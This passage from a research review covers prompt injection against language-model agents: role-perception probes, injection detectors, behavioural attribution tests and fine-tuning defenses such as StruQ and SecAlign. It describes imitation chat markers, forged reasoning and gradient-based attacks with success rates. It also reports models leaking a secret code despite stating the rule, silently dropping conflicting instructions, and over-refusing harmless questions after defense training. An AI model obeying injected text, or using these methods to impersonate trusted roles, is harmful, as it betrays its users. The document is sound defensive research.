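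### Studies that change role representations directly

Other work from 2026 succeeded in changing behavior by editing activations. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical neutral descriptions in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the activations in 25 open models. For each layer they computed the ratio

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

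where D is the distance between the activations of the same text in two roles. If the assistant version is 10 units from each of the others and these are 3 units apart, R is 0.3, and the assistant version clearly stands out. In 13 of the 25 models, the activations set the model's own messages apart in this way. In the other 12 they did not, so results from one model may not apply to the next.

Seven of the 13 models could also say that they had written a message in the assistant role. Li and colleagues edited the activations of six of these, one of them in two modes. At each layer they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along them with the user version's. The models then claimed their own messages at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse edit made them claim the user's messages, although the size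 of this effect varied widely. Editing eight random directions generally had far less effect, and the edited models still answered unrelated questions about the text correctly at least 93 percent of the time.

The edits also changed how models behaved when they weren't asked who had written a message. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message announced that they would choose the secret number, so a model had to attribute the message to the right player to take the correct part. In the five setups that met the conditions for the test, including gpt-oss-20b, at least one edit shifted the model's part in the predicted direction, and none shifted it in the opposite direction.

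These experiments come closer to demonstrating causation than the steering in Mogford's replication, and they show that a few directions can have a large effect. However, the texts were neutral and 49 to 65 tokens long, so their style never conflicted with the tags, and the experiments measured attribution or play in a game, not compliance with an injected command. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning, recognition also depended heavily on an empty reasoning block that the template adds to assistant messages. When Li and colleagues left the block out, the probability that the model claimed its own message fell from 79 to 10 percent.

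In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models system and user messages with contradictory instructions, such as one asking for plain text and the other for JSON, and trained probes to predict which one the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe was right 97 percent of the time. A classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions reached 80 percent, so the activations contained information beyond those two features. The figures were 95 and 75 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 93 and 77 percent for gpt-oss-20b.

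When the system and user messages conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user. In a subset of four conflicts, it followed the system message in 13 percent of usable answers. Steering along the average of four probe directions, one from each conflict, raised this to 53 percent. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it to only 16 percent and caused refusals and repetition. Three standard ways of fitting a probe produced directions that were far from parallel, although all separated the outcomes well.

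A direction that predicts a model's behavior well can therefore be nearly useless for controlling it, which supports Ye's reply to Mogford. But these probes predict which of the conflicting instructions the model will follow, rather than detecting who wrote them. They also transferred poorly between types of conflict in the two models for which the researchers report that test, which suggests that they partly detect the kind of answer the model is about to give. They cannot show whether Llama-3.1-8B misperceives the system message or gives it little weight.

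No experiment has yet combined these methods with an attack. Researchers could edit the model's activations on forged reasoning so that they match those of ordinary user text along a few role directions, as Li and colleagues did with neutral messages. They could then test whether compliance falls more than it does after random edits of the same size. They would also need to check that the model still understands the passage.

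### Role probes as detectors

A probe can be useful as a detector even if nobody knows whether the feature it measures causes the model's behavior. The software that assembles the input records the true role of every message, so a probe's reading of role can be checked against it. Most hidden states, such as whether a model represents a statement as true, have no certain answer to check against. If a probe of the model's activations classifies tokens in a tool result as user text, the software can flag the mismatch before the model acts. Ye and colleagues left this application as an open question, and Edelman and colleagues built it to detect role spoofing, in which injected text impersonates the user.

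The researchers first tried asking the model whether the user had sent a quoted passage. This worked very well in their initial tests, where the model gave the wrong source for part of a tool result if and only if that part was an injection that had fooled it. But asking about every passage takes a lot of computation, and the attacker can influence the answer. When the injected text included an instruction about how to answer such questions, the method caught almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and 25 percent of those on Qwen3.5-27B. A role probe caught all the attacks on both models. A probe also takes little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway.

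Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on imitation conversations whose messages consisted of random tokens. The conversations used each model's own format, with real special tokens, and followed a plausible order of turns. For example, a tool result always followed a tool call. Message lengths varied around a median of 40 tokens, and even the tool names were random. From each of 86,650 such documents, the researchers took eight tokens in tool results and eight in user or assistant messages, and trained the probe to distinguish the two groups using the activations of all layers together.

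Random tokens serve the same purpose as the identical web passages of Ye and colleagues, because the words give no clue to the role. Edelman and colleagues say the important change was using whole conversations instead of single messages. This plausibly matters because single messages contain no change of speaker, whereas a detector must detect when a tool result seems to turn into a user message halfway through. In one example they show, the scores inside an injected tool result rose on the parts that imitated the user and the assistant, but not on the part that imitated another tool result.

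A tool result's score is the highest score of any token in it. An attacker therefore cannot hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text, as they could if the token scores were averaged. However, a single odd token can cause a false alarm.

The probes detected more than 99 percent of the attacks in the test with no false positives, for both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. They outperformed probes trained directly on injections. They also outperformed probes in the style of Ye and colleagues, even though Edelman and colleagues tried more than 100 versions of these for each model and kept the best.

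How much this means depends on the test cases. The clean set consisted of:

- 128 runs in AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection against agents
- 1,516 runs in the researchers' own testbed of short tasks involving bank accounts, calendars, documents, email and climate control
- 512 agent conversations from a public Nvidia dataset

Zero false alarms in 2,156 independent cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 percent (at 95 percent confidence), or 1,400 per million clean runs. These 2,156 cases were not fully independent, since 70 percent came from a testbed with only 24 tasks. For the Nvidia conversations alone, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.6 percent. The researchers also read the result off a curve covering all possible thresholds, while an operator would have to fix one in advance. None of the three sources was chosen for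 tool results that legitimately quote a dialogue, where one would expect false alarms first.

The attacks ranged from imitated style alone to full imitations of the chat format, but the test kept only those that made the model carry out the injected task at least once in eight runs. This is reasonable for a safety device, since an attack that never works does no harm, but it means the 99 percent applies only to attacks that fool the model. The probe cannot detect an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone, as Edelman and colleagues acknowledge. The test also used fixed kinds of injection, and an attacker who could observe the detector's decisions might find wording that keeps the score low.

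Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, got much weaker results from role probes. They compared five kinds of internal signal on 2,000 attacks for each of two models, with 1,000 identically formatted clean inputs as a control. Their adapted role probe reached an AUC of 0.71 on a Qwen model and 0.77 on a Gemma model, while the best of the five signals reached 0.84 on Qwen and 0.94 on Gemma.

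Several differences explain much of the gap. Gupta and Tembey placed the untrusted text inside the user's message, under a heading that identified it as external content. Its true role was therefore user, and the software had no boundary between roles to check. Their probe measured how much the text resembled a system message, but many attacks do not imitate one. They also counted both failed and successful attacks. On successful attacks alone, the role probe improved to 0.82 and 0.80, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 on failed attacks. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that the score rises with attack success.

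The strongest signal for successful attacks was how far the model's attention shifted away from the trusted instruction, which is closer to the act of obeying. It had an AUC of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. By contrast, a classifier trained to recognize injections did better on attacks that failed than on ones that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey cite a study of Qwen3-8B that examined 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47 percent of them, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action. To catch every kind of prompt injection, an operator would need to combine several signals, including a role probe for text that impersonates a trusted role.

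### Using probe scores in training

Ye and colleagues suggest using probes to evaluate defenses. Suppose training on mismatched examples makes a model ignore user-like commands in tool results. If the probe's user score for those commands also falls, the training has probably changed how the model perceives roles. If the score stays high, the model may only have learned to recognize suspicious text. Researchers would need to fit a new probe after training, because training may change what the old probe's directions represent.

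A probe could also serve as a training signal, which is a different use from the detector of Edelman and colleagues, who leave the model's weights unchanged. The simplest version would add a second term to the training loss:

L_total = L + λ Σ −log P(true role | hₜ)

The first term is the usual loss on the model's replies. The second term is large when the probe assigns a token to the wrong role, and λ sets its weight. This second term would also apply to user and tool text, which the usual loss masks.

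Training against the probe could improve the probe's results without changing the model's decisions. The model could store the correct role along the directions the probe measures while the rest of the network still relied on style. This is a realistic concern because the most accurate direction in the experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues had almost no control over behavior. A probe used as a training target would also no longer be an independent check. Any such method would therefore need a test of behavior on unfamiliar mismatches between role and style, and a separate probe not used in training.

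## Behavioural tests of who a model thinks is speaking

Only their developers can probe the activations of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. Everyone else has to infer role perception from the models' replies, either by asking a model who sent a passage or by checking whether it follows an instruction placed in a particular role. These tests are less direct than probes, but they can be used on the models that most people use.

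### Asking the model who said what

Edelman and colleagues call their question test "Who Said What". They give the model a whole conversation and choose a snippet of a few consecutive tokens that appears only once. A final user message asks a yes-or-no question: was the message containing the snippet a tool result? The researchers then compare the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next token.

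One condition tests misleading content. The researchers merged several consecutive messages from real agent conversations into one, without markers between them. A single user message might then contain a request, the assistant's reply, a tool result and another request. The snippet comes from the middle of the merged message, where the text sounds like a different role from the one that contains it.

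The other condition tests imitation markers. The messages contain random web text, so the wording gives no clue to the sender, and imitation markers with a false role name surround part of that text. The researchers tried several styles of marker on each model and reported the most effective.

Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by misleading content than by imitation markers. Gemini's results resemble the any-marker rule in the small transformer described earlier, while GPT-5.4 seems to rely more on content. A model that used only the real special tokens would pass both tests.

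Edelman and colleagues warn that the results appear sensitive to the wording of the question, and they do not claim that any model consistently relies on one mixture of cues. The wording may matter because the question can be ambiguous. If a user message contains copied tool output, a model might answer yes because a tool wrote those words, which confuses authorship with provenance but is not absurd. The two conditions are also not strictly comparable, since only the imitation markers were chosen to suit each model.

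Li and colleagues also asked models who had written a message, using the neutral texts, which have no misleading style. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77 percent for text in the assistant role and at most 7 percent for the same text elsewhere. But most of the 25 models did not recognize their own messages, and the order of the conversation affected the result. Gemma-4-31B failed when the message opened the conversation but succeeded when the message answered a user's request, as assistant messages normally do.

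### Comparing injected requests with genuine ones

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether models act on injected requests. Their injections combined user-like wording with imitation markers, so both cues falsely indicated that the text came from the user.

The success rate of an injection is hard to interpret alone, because some tasks in AgentDojo are plainly malicious and a model may refuse them whoever asks. If a model carries out 30 percent of injected tasks, it may have attributed the rest to a tool, or it may have attributed them to the user and refused anyway. The researchers therefore let the model finish the user's original task, then had the real user ask for the malicious one, and measured how often the model complied. Dividing the injection success rate by this control rate gives the injection-to-control ratio. A ratio near 100 percent means that the model carried out malicious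 tasks about as often when they were injected as when the user asked for them.

They drew more than 100 random pairs of user and malicious tasks per model from AgentDojo's workspace tasks.

| Model | Injected | User asks (control) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
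| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

Claude Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100 percent by less than the margin of error. A low ratio does not make a model safer overall. Claude Sonnet 5 had a much lower ratio than Opus 5 but carried out more of the injected tasks, because it refused fewer requests of any kind.

The researchers' own testbed handles refusals differently, by drawing the user's task and the injected task from the same pool. Each task requires the model to look something up and then take one action, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, so doing nothing is never correct. No two tasks lead to the same action, so the model's action shows which request it followed. Without injections, every model made the correct tool call more than 95 percent of the time.

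Injections succeeded 100 percent of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most resistant model in this test but had one of the highest ratios in AgentDojo, where Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest. Neither test alone is therefore enough to rank models by how well they track roles.

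Both tests assume a permissive setting in which the attacker can put any text into a tool result and the software does not escape it (rewrite characters such as quotation marks and line breaks as codes). The attacker still cannot insert real special tokens. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results, so these figures are not comparable with its usual scores. With AgentDojo's default format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6 percent, but the injection did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and escaping of line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 83.6 percent for Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps, but how much depends on the format and the model.

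These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who found that injections usually became much weaker when ordinary tokens replaced the real special tokens. Their exception, Qwen3-8B, may explain part of the difference. The replacement lowered the injection success rate on that model by only 8 percentage points, because the model could recognize the imitation as a new turn by reasoning about its text. When they suppressed the reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. Models that reason well may therefore be more likely to accept an imitation marker, although nobody has tested this on the closed models.

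The usual protection is a standard tokenizer option that splits special tokens in untrusted text, but it splits only those that the developer has declared special. Zhan and colleagues also found that the option does not split the markers around tool results in 33 of 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face.

### Separating position, role and label

An injected command usually comes later in the input than the user's request, so a model that favors the latest instruction might obey the command without mistaking its source. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated an instruction's position from its real role and from any written label that names its source.

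Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the study's 1,080 scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario has up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. In one, an operator policy, a configuration file, the user's message, a tool result and a saved note each contain a different rule for capitalizing and joining the words in field names. The researchers moved the instructions around without changing their wording and collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open models. They tested most of the models both with and without reasoning, which made 26 setups. Ordinary code checked which instruction each reply followed.

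The table shows the range across setups in each model family. The percentages count only replies that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two instructions wins, same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two instructions wins, separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Operator policy at the start wins against a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

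When conflicting instructions were in one message, the models usually followed the first. When the same instructions were in separate messages, this preference weakened or reversed. The Qwen models usually followed a later instruction over the operator's policy, whereas the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank developer messages above user messages, usually followed the policy. The contrast is less clear for gpt-oss-20b, which often took no action. Including those replies lowers the share in which it followed the policy from 63 to 35 percent.

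Laddha and colleagues then compared a policy in the real system or developer message with the same text, including its "operator policy" label, in a user message. If models relied on role tags to assign authority, the policy should have succeeded more often in the system or developer message. But in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, it succeeded less often there in all 26 setups, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

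This does not show that a written label outweighs a role tag, because moving the policy also changed its position relative to the tool descriptions, which the templates put in the system or developer message. The drop did not appear in any setup for formatting tasks, which had no tools. For gpt-oss, using the real role raised the policy's success by 11 to 26 points in the remaining task types. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it about 88 percent of the time in a real developer message and 54 to 63 percent of the time as labeled user text. The tag clearly affects these models, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the task and on what surrounds the instruction.

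The instructions were mostly single lines, and realistic surrounding text reduced the gpt-oss policy's success by a further 15 to 30 points. When models followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9 percent of their replies pointed out the conflict or hedged, so a user would seldom learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

Position is less of a problem for the injection-to-control ratio, because the genuine request in the control condition also comes late in the conversation. The match is imperfect, since only the injected request competes with an unfinished task.

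Written labels have some influence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a piece of information and changed only a line of text describing its source as trusted or untrusted. Changing this label altered the model's action in 5.4 percent of cases when the information competed with the correct action, and in 1.7 percent when the information supported it. Competing information marked as untrusted still reduced the model's support for the correct action about half as much as the same information marked as trusted. The label was ordinary text that anyone could write, so the experiment measured responses to a stated source rather than to a real role.

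### The same wrong claim in different roles

Roles also affect whether a model challenges a claim. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own thoughts while it was solving a problem. They kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting the step, then asked it to audit its reasoning.

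In the comparison conditions, the claim appeared verbatim in a user message, a tool result or a memory block in the system message. A separate judge model decided whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table shows how often replies did so in five of the 12 combinations of model and subject.

| Model and subject | Own thoughts only | Also in user message | Also in tool result | Also in system memory |
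|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, math | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, math | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b, math | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one other role produced a statistically significant increase, and the largest increase in each was between 23 and 93 percentage points. The increase for gpt-oss-20b was not significant, perhaps because it already flagged most errors.

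Repetition alone does not explain the effect. Repeating the claim inside the model's own thoughts raised the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on math by only 7 points, which was not significant. Setting the claim apart with brackets, a prefix or tags that named no role raised the rate from 17 percent to between 33 and 40 percent. Putting it in a memory block in the system role raised the rate to 70 percent. The word "memory" accounted for part of that last increase, since a meaningless tag in the same role raised the rate less.

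Instructions in the system role have the most authority, yet on math problems models often challenged claims in that role more than claims in any other. Role tags therefore affect more than which instructions take priority. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives models much practice in responding to text from others and little in disputing their own thoughts.

In another test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim in its final answer about 83 percent of the time when the claim was in its own thoughts, and at most 3.3 percent of the time when the same claim was in another role. This supports the earlier concern about a pasted reply stating that a backup is complete, because a model that mistook the statement for its own would be less likely to check it. But a one-sentence instruction to trust its memory without checking raised the rate for the memory block from 3.3 to 70 percent.

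Each combination had about 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct itself, and most of the models are now old. Relabeling the claim also changed the text of the responses more than the final answers, which changed little. The models often recalculated the correct answer without mentioning the error.

### What replies cannot show

When a model obeys an injected command, none of these tests shows whether it misread the source or disregarded the instruction hierarchy.

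Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tried to locate such failures by reading models' written reasoning. A model can overlook the relevant instruction, resolve a conflict wrongly, or resolve it correctly and then break the rule in its reply. In one example, a model's reasoning included the rule that the answer must not contain a secret code, but the answer contained it anyway. On safety tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 most often failed in this last way, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures mostly came from resolving the conflict wrongly.

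Even this method does not isolate role confusion, because wrong resolution includes both mistaking an instruction's source and ranking correctly identified sources in the wrong order. Kariyappa and Suh also caution that written reasoning is not always an accurate record of what the model computed. Leong (2026) withdrew an earlier conclusion that models detected forged authority and obeyed it anyway, in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The keyword search behind that conclusion had mostly matched negated phrases, and in a new run only 25 of 509 replies that carried out the command also expressed doubt.

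Asking the model directly is a useful test, but a model that answers correctly may not use the information when it acts. In a test by Kariyappa and Suh, the system message told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and a later user message asked for French. As the number of unrelated exchanges between these messages rose from one to eight, the share of replies that obeyed the system message fell from 62 percent to zero. When asked, the model still detected the conflict almost perfectly. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in their number-guessing game, where two models could say they had written a message but did not use this to work out which player they were.

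*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), measured how often a model's actions disagree with its answers about who wrote a text. The researchers inserted text into the model's own turn that argued against its usual preference, for instance for blockbuster games when it normally chose indie games. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it said someone else had written the text. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two measures disagreed in 32 to 40 percent of trials. The model sometimes said someone else had written the text but still followed its argument, and sometimes rejected the argument but claimed the text as its own.

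The two measures also responded to different cues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to call it foreign, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended more on whether the text opposed the model's preference. The text was in the assistant role, so this experiment concerns authorship, but the same caution applies to questions about provenance.

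The best behavioral evidence that injections cause models to misattribute text comes from Edelman and colleagues' first detector. In that test, two open models misstated the source of exactly those injections that had succeeded against them. If the models had identified the source correctly and followed the injections anyway, they should have been able to name it. The evidence is limited to those two models and to injections that impersonate someone.

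## Fine-tuning on text whose style contradicts its role label

Mismatched examples put text in the style of one role under the tag of another, so a model has to use the tag to respond correctly. Researchers began fine-tuning models on such examples in 2024 to protect them against prompt injection. The models became much harder to hijack, but later tests found that some of them had learned to rely on new shortcuts instead of the tag.

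### Making a mismatched example

A developer takes text typical of one role, puts it in a message tagged with another role, and writes the response that the tagged role calls for. In the earlier example, the user-like sentence "Give me the answer in French" appears in a web page, so the target response stays in English.

The opposite kind of example puts tool-like text in the user role. For example, a user types a line that looks like a weather service record giving 18 degrees for Bern, then asks what the service is reporting. No tool has run, so the target response is a call to the weather tool. If the same record had arrived as a tool result, the target would be a sentence reporting the 18 degrees.

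Some components of style matter more than others. Forged reasoning is typically clipped and full of commands, and Ye and colleagues found that changing only its syntax lowered its success rate from 61 to 26 percent, about two thirds of the effect of a full rewrite. A dataset that mismatched only topics and vocabulary would leave much of this syntactic cue in place.

The developer also has to choose how many examples to mismatch. Let *m* be the share of messages with a misleading style, and suppose that user and tool messages are equally common. A model that goes by style alone is then right about at most 1 − *m* of them, and on the scale of the content score described earlier, the style of a whole message is worth at most

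ln [(1 − m) / m]

points. This is 4.6 points if 1 percent of messages are mismatched, 1.1 points at 25 percent and 0 at 50 percent. Without mismatched examples there is no such ceiling, because every further word adds evidence. Above 50 percent, style would become informative again, in reverse. The remaining clean examples keep the model good at ordinary work. Some kinds of mismatch should appear only in the test.

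### StruQ and SecAlign

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, divided a model's input into a slot for the developer's instruction and a slot for data, such as an email to classify. Reserved tokens mark the slots, and a filter deletes any copies of these tokens from the data. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to follow instructions only in the instruction slot.

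They built the training set from an ordinary collection of instructions, data and responses. Half the examples stayed as they were. In a quarter, the researchers added an instruction from another, randomly chosen example to the end of the data. In the last quarter they added imitation markers as well, so that the data seemed to contain a separate exchange. Examples without any data stayed clean in all three groups. The target was always the response to the original instruction, and the loss was the usual one:

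L = −ln p(y₊ | x)

Here *x* is the whole input and y₊ is the correct response.

In the test, 208 examples contained an added instruction to print a fixed word. Neither this instruction nor the imitation markers in the test had appeared in training. Before training, the strongest handwritten attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time on both Llama and Mistral. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2 percent of the time. A judge model preferred Llama's answers to a reference model's about as often as before (67.6 percent, up from 67.2) and Mistral's slightly less often (78.7 percent, down from 80.0). StruQ was much less effective against automated attacks that use a model's gradients to search for wording that works. These still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama and 56 percent on Mistral.

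A comparison with BIPIA, another fine-tuning defense from the same period, suggests why the choice of training examples matters. BIPIA cut its model's usefulness score from 53.9 to 26.0 percent. With BIPIA, one kind of attack succeeded 5 percent of the time on BIPIA's own test data but 54 percent of the time on StruQ's. Chen and colleagues point out that BIPIA's training data included no clean examples and took its injected instructions from a different source than its legitimate ones. A model could therefore learn to ignore instructions of a certain kind wherever they appeared. StruQ took both kinds of instruction from the same collection, so the main difference between them was the slot they were in.

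*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) keeps this way of building examples but changes the loss. StruQ's loss raises the probability of the correct response without directly lowering that of the injected one. Because there are so many possible responses, a model can learn to favor the correct response and still give the injected one a substantial probability. SecAlign therefore trains on triples of an input, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data contains the function's task, checking whether a number is prime, along with the injected question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred response is the function, and the rejected response is that dinosaurs are extinct. The rejected response doesn't have to be written specially, because the dataset already contains it as the answer to the injected question.

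The loss is that of direct preference optimization, a common method for training a model to prefer one response to another:

L = −ln σ(β [ln (p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)) − ln (p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x))])

Here p₀ is the probability under the model before this training, σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the log-probability of the rejected response falls by 30 while that of the preferred response stays the same, the loss falls to 0.05. In an experiment with Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the injected response to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300.

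SecAlign used no clean examples and relied on the comparison with p₀ to keep the model from drifting. The data contained only an added instruction in 90 percent of the examples and also contained imitation markers in the other 10 percent. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time without a defense, 45 percent with StruQ and 8 percent with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 89, 27 and 1 percent.

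### What the successors found

SecAlign always placed the added instruction at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction. An agent's system message often contains instructions, and the user's request comes after them, so the defended model treated the request as an injection and returned nothing. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8 percent of the ordinary user tasks in AgentDojo without a defense and 6.2 percent with SecAlign. No injections succeeded against the SecAlign model on AgentDojo, but an agent that returns nothing cannot carry out an injected task either.

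*Meta-SecAlign* made two changes. It put the injected instruction at the beginning of the data in 45 percent of examples and at the end in another 45 percent, and the remaining 10 percent contained imitation markers. It also replaced the target responses, which an outdated model had written, with the model's own responses to the same input without the injection. Either change alone raised task completion to only 15.5 percent. With both changes, task completion was 84.5 percent, and injections succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent without a defense.

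The improvement over the undefended model is specific to Llama-3.3-70B, which before the training often failed to make a valid tool call or repeated its calls. The researchers could not explain why their training removed these faults. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more typical, with task completion falling slightly from 89.7 to 87.6 percent and injection success falling from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

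Two further tests suggest that the 70B model had learned more than to ignore text at the edges of the data. For instructions injected into the middle of 11,000 news articles, where training never put them, the attack success rate fell from 52.9 percent to zero. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite sentences that were commands, it paraphrased them correctly 78.9 percent of the time, up from 19.8 percent, which it could not have done by merely ignoring commands. But in another test, gradient-based attacks still succeeded 47 percent of the time.

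In the examples Chen and colleagues give, the trusted instruction always comes before the data, so a model could use order as a cue, following the earliest instruction and ignoring later ones wherever they appear in the data. The training data also includes text that sounds like a user in the data slot, but never text that sounds like data in the user's message.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in StruQ and SecAlign models by putting two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Without a defense, Llama-3 declined 0.5 percent of the first questions and 4 percent of the second. After StruQ training, it declined 6 percent of the first and 90 percent of the second. A Mistral model with SecAlign declined 1.1 percent of the first and 89.6 percent of the second. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override",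 could raise false refusals by up to 50 percent.

Neither method trains on refusals, so the models had probably learned to leave later questions unanswered, as expected from where the injections appeared in training. But the test is based on whether a question is harmless rather than which role it came from. A model that follows roles should also leave a harmless question unanswered if it arrives in the data slot. The figures therefore measure lost usefulness better than they measure errors about roles.

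### Training without attacks and testing with them

All these defenses were trained on injections and tested on other injections. Wang and colleagues argue that such a test cannot distinguish a model that has learned roles from one that has learned what attacks look like, because the attacks always come from the same role.

Their experiment with GPT-3.5, described earlier, separates the two explanations by moving the same text between roles. The fine-tuned model refused more than 99 percent of the time whether the instruction to lift a restriction came from the user or the system, while the original model refused less often when it came from the system. A defense test that put the instruction only in the user's message would have given both models near-perfect scores and would not have shown that the fine-tuned model had lost sensitivity to the system role.

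For their main experiments, the researchers removed attacks from the training data and used harmless user text whose style conflicts with its role. The system message always contains the instruction, and the user message always contains data. GPT-4 wrote user inputs that a model could read either as data or as a request. One system message, for example, asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The target is "Hypothetical", while a model that took the question as a request would discuss immortality. The set contained about 2,300 such examples with 50 different system instructions.

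The tests used attacks that players wrote for two online games, Gandalf and Tensor Trust. The system message told the model to check a password, and the user's text was an attempt to extract the instructions or gain access without the password. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted these attacks.

| Test | Original model | Trained on benign examples | With swapped examples added |
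|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The benign examples helped a lot, but the model still failed most of the Tensor Trust attacks. In one simple failure, the user asked for a grammar check of the words "Access Granted", and the model obeyed instead of checking the password. System messages in training had contained tasks like grammar checks. The researchers suspected that the model was choosing which text to obey by the type of task, so they swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples. A model that followed roles should have answered differently after the swap, but this model's replies stayed largely the same.

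They therefore added training examples that swap the system and user texts, with a target response that ignores the original system text, now in the user message. Resistance to extraction rose from 33 to 96 percent, and resistance to hijacking rose from 33 to 72 percent. The added examples also made the training set larger, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data. But more examples of the original kind would still have shown each type of task in the same role.

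The new model had a different weakness. It became much easier to hijack when the system message began with general remarks, such as that the model is an AI assistant, before giving the task. Real system messages often begin this way, but the ones used in training contained only the task. Putting the same remarks after the task did far less harm.

To find the cause, the researchers built a simpler attack in which the user's text tries to make the model begin its reply with a certain word. The model resisted every time when the task came first, but less than half the time when the first remarks were inserted before it. The meaning of the extra sentences might have distracted the model, so the researchers also tried inserting meaningless blank tokens and, in another version, changing only the position numbers that the model receives with each token. The model again gradually stopped treating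 the task as an instruction as the task moved further from the start. They concluded that the model treated the text nearest the start as privileged and gave equal weight to everything after it.

Training on system messages with inserted remarks reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues then made the boundary between roles more visible in the input by leaving a gap in the position numbers.

### How training against misleading style can expose another error

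Edelman and colleagues studied the same process in an artificial language, where they controlled every cue. They drew the words of each message at random from one of four distributions, one each for users, tools, the model's replies to users and its replies to tool results. To predict the words of a reply, a network has to determine whether the preceding message came from a user or a tool. Messages were 1 to 128 tokens long, with a mean of 32.

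They trained two-layer transformers in three phases. In the pretraining phase described earlier, most conversations had no markers, and the rest had imitation markers that correctly named the speaker. The second phase, which corresponds to chat training, used ordinary conversations with real special tokens. In the final phase, half the conversations contained mismatched messages, either user messages with tool words or tool messages with user words, and the replies followed the real role. This phase ran for 400 steps of 512 conversations, so each network saw about 100,000 mismatched conversations. In the last two phases, only the replies counted toward the loss.

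The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the right reply distribution than to the wrong one, and they repeated the training from 64 random starting points. After the second phase, the networks were nearly perfect on clean conversations. Imitation markers did not cause errors, but misleading words did, because the networks relied almost entirely on nearby words and made little use of markers of any kind.

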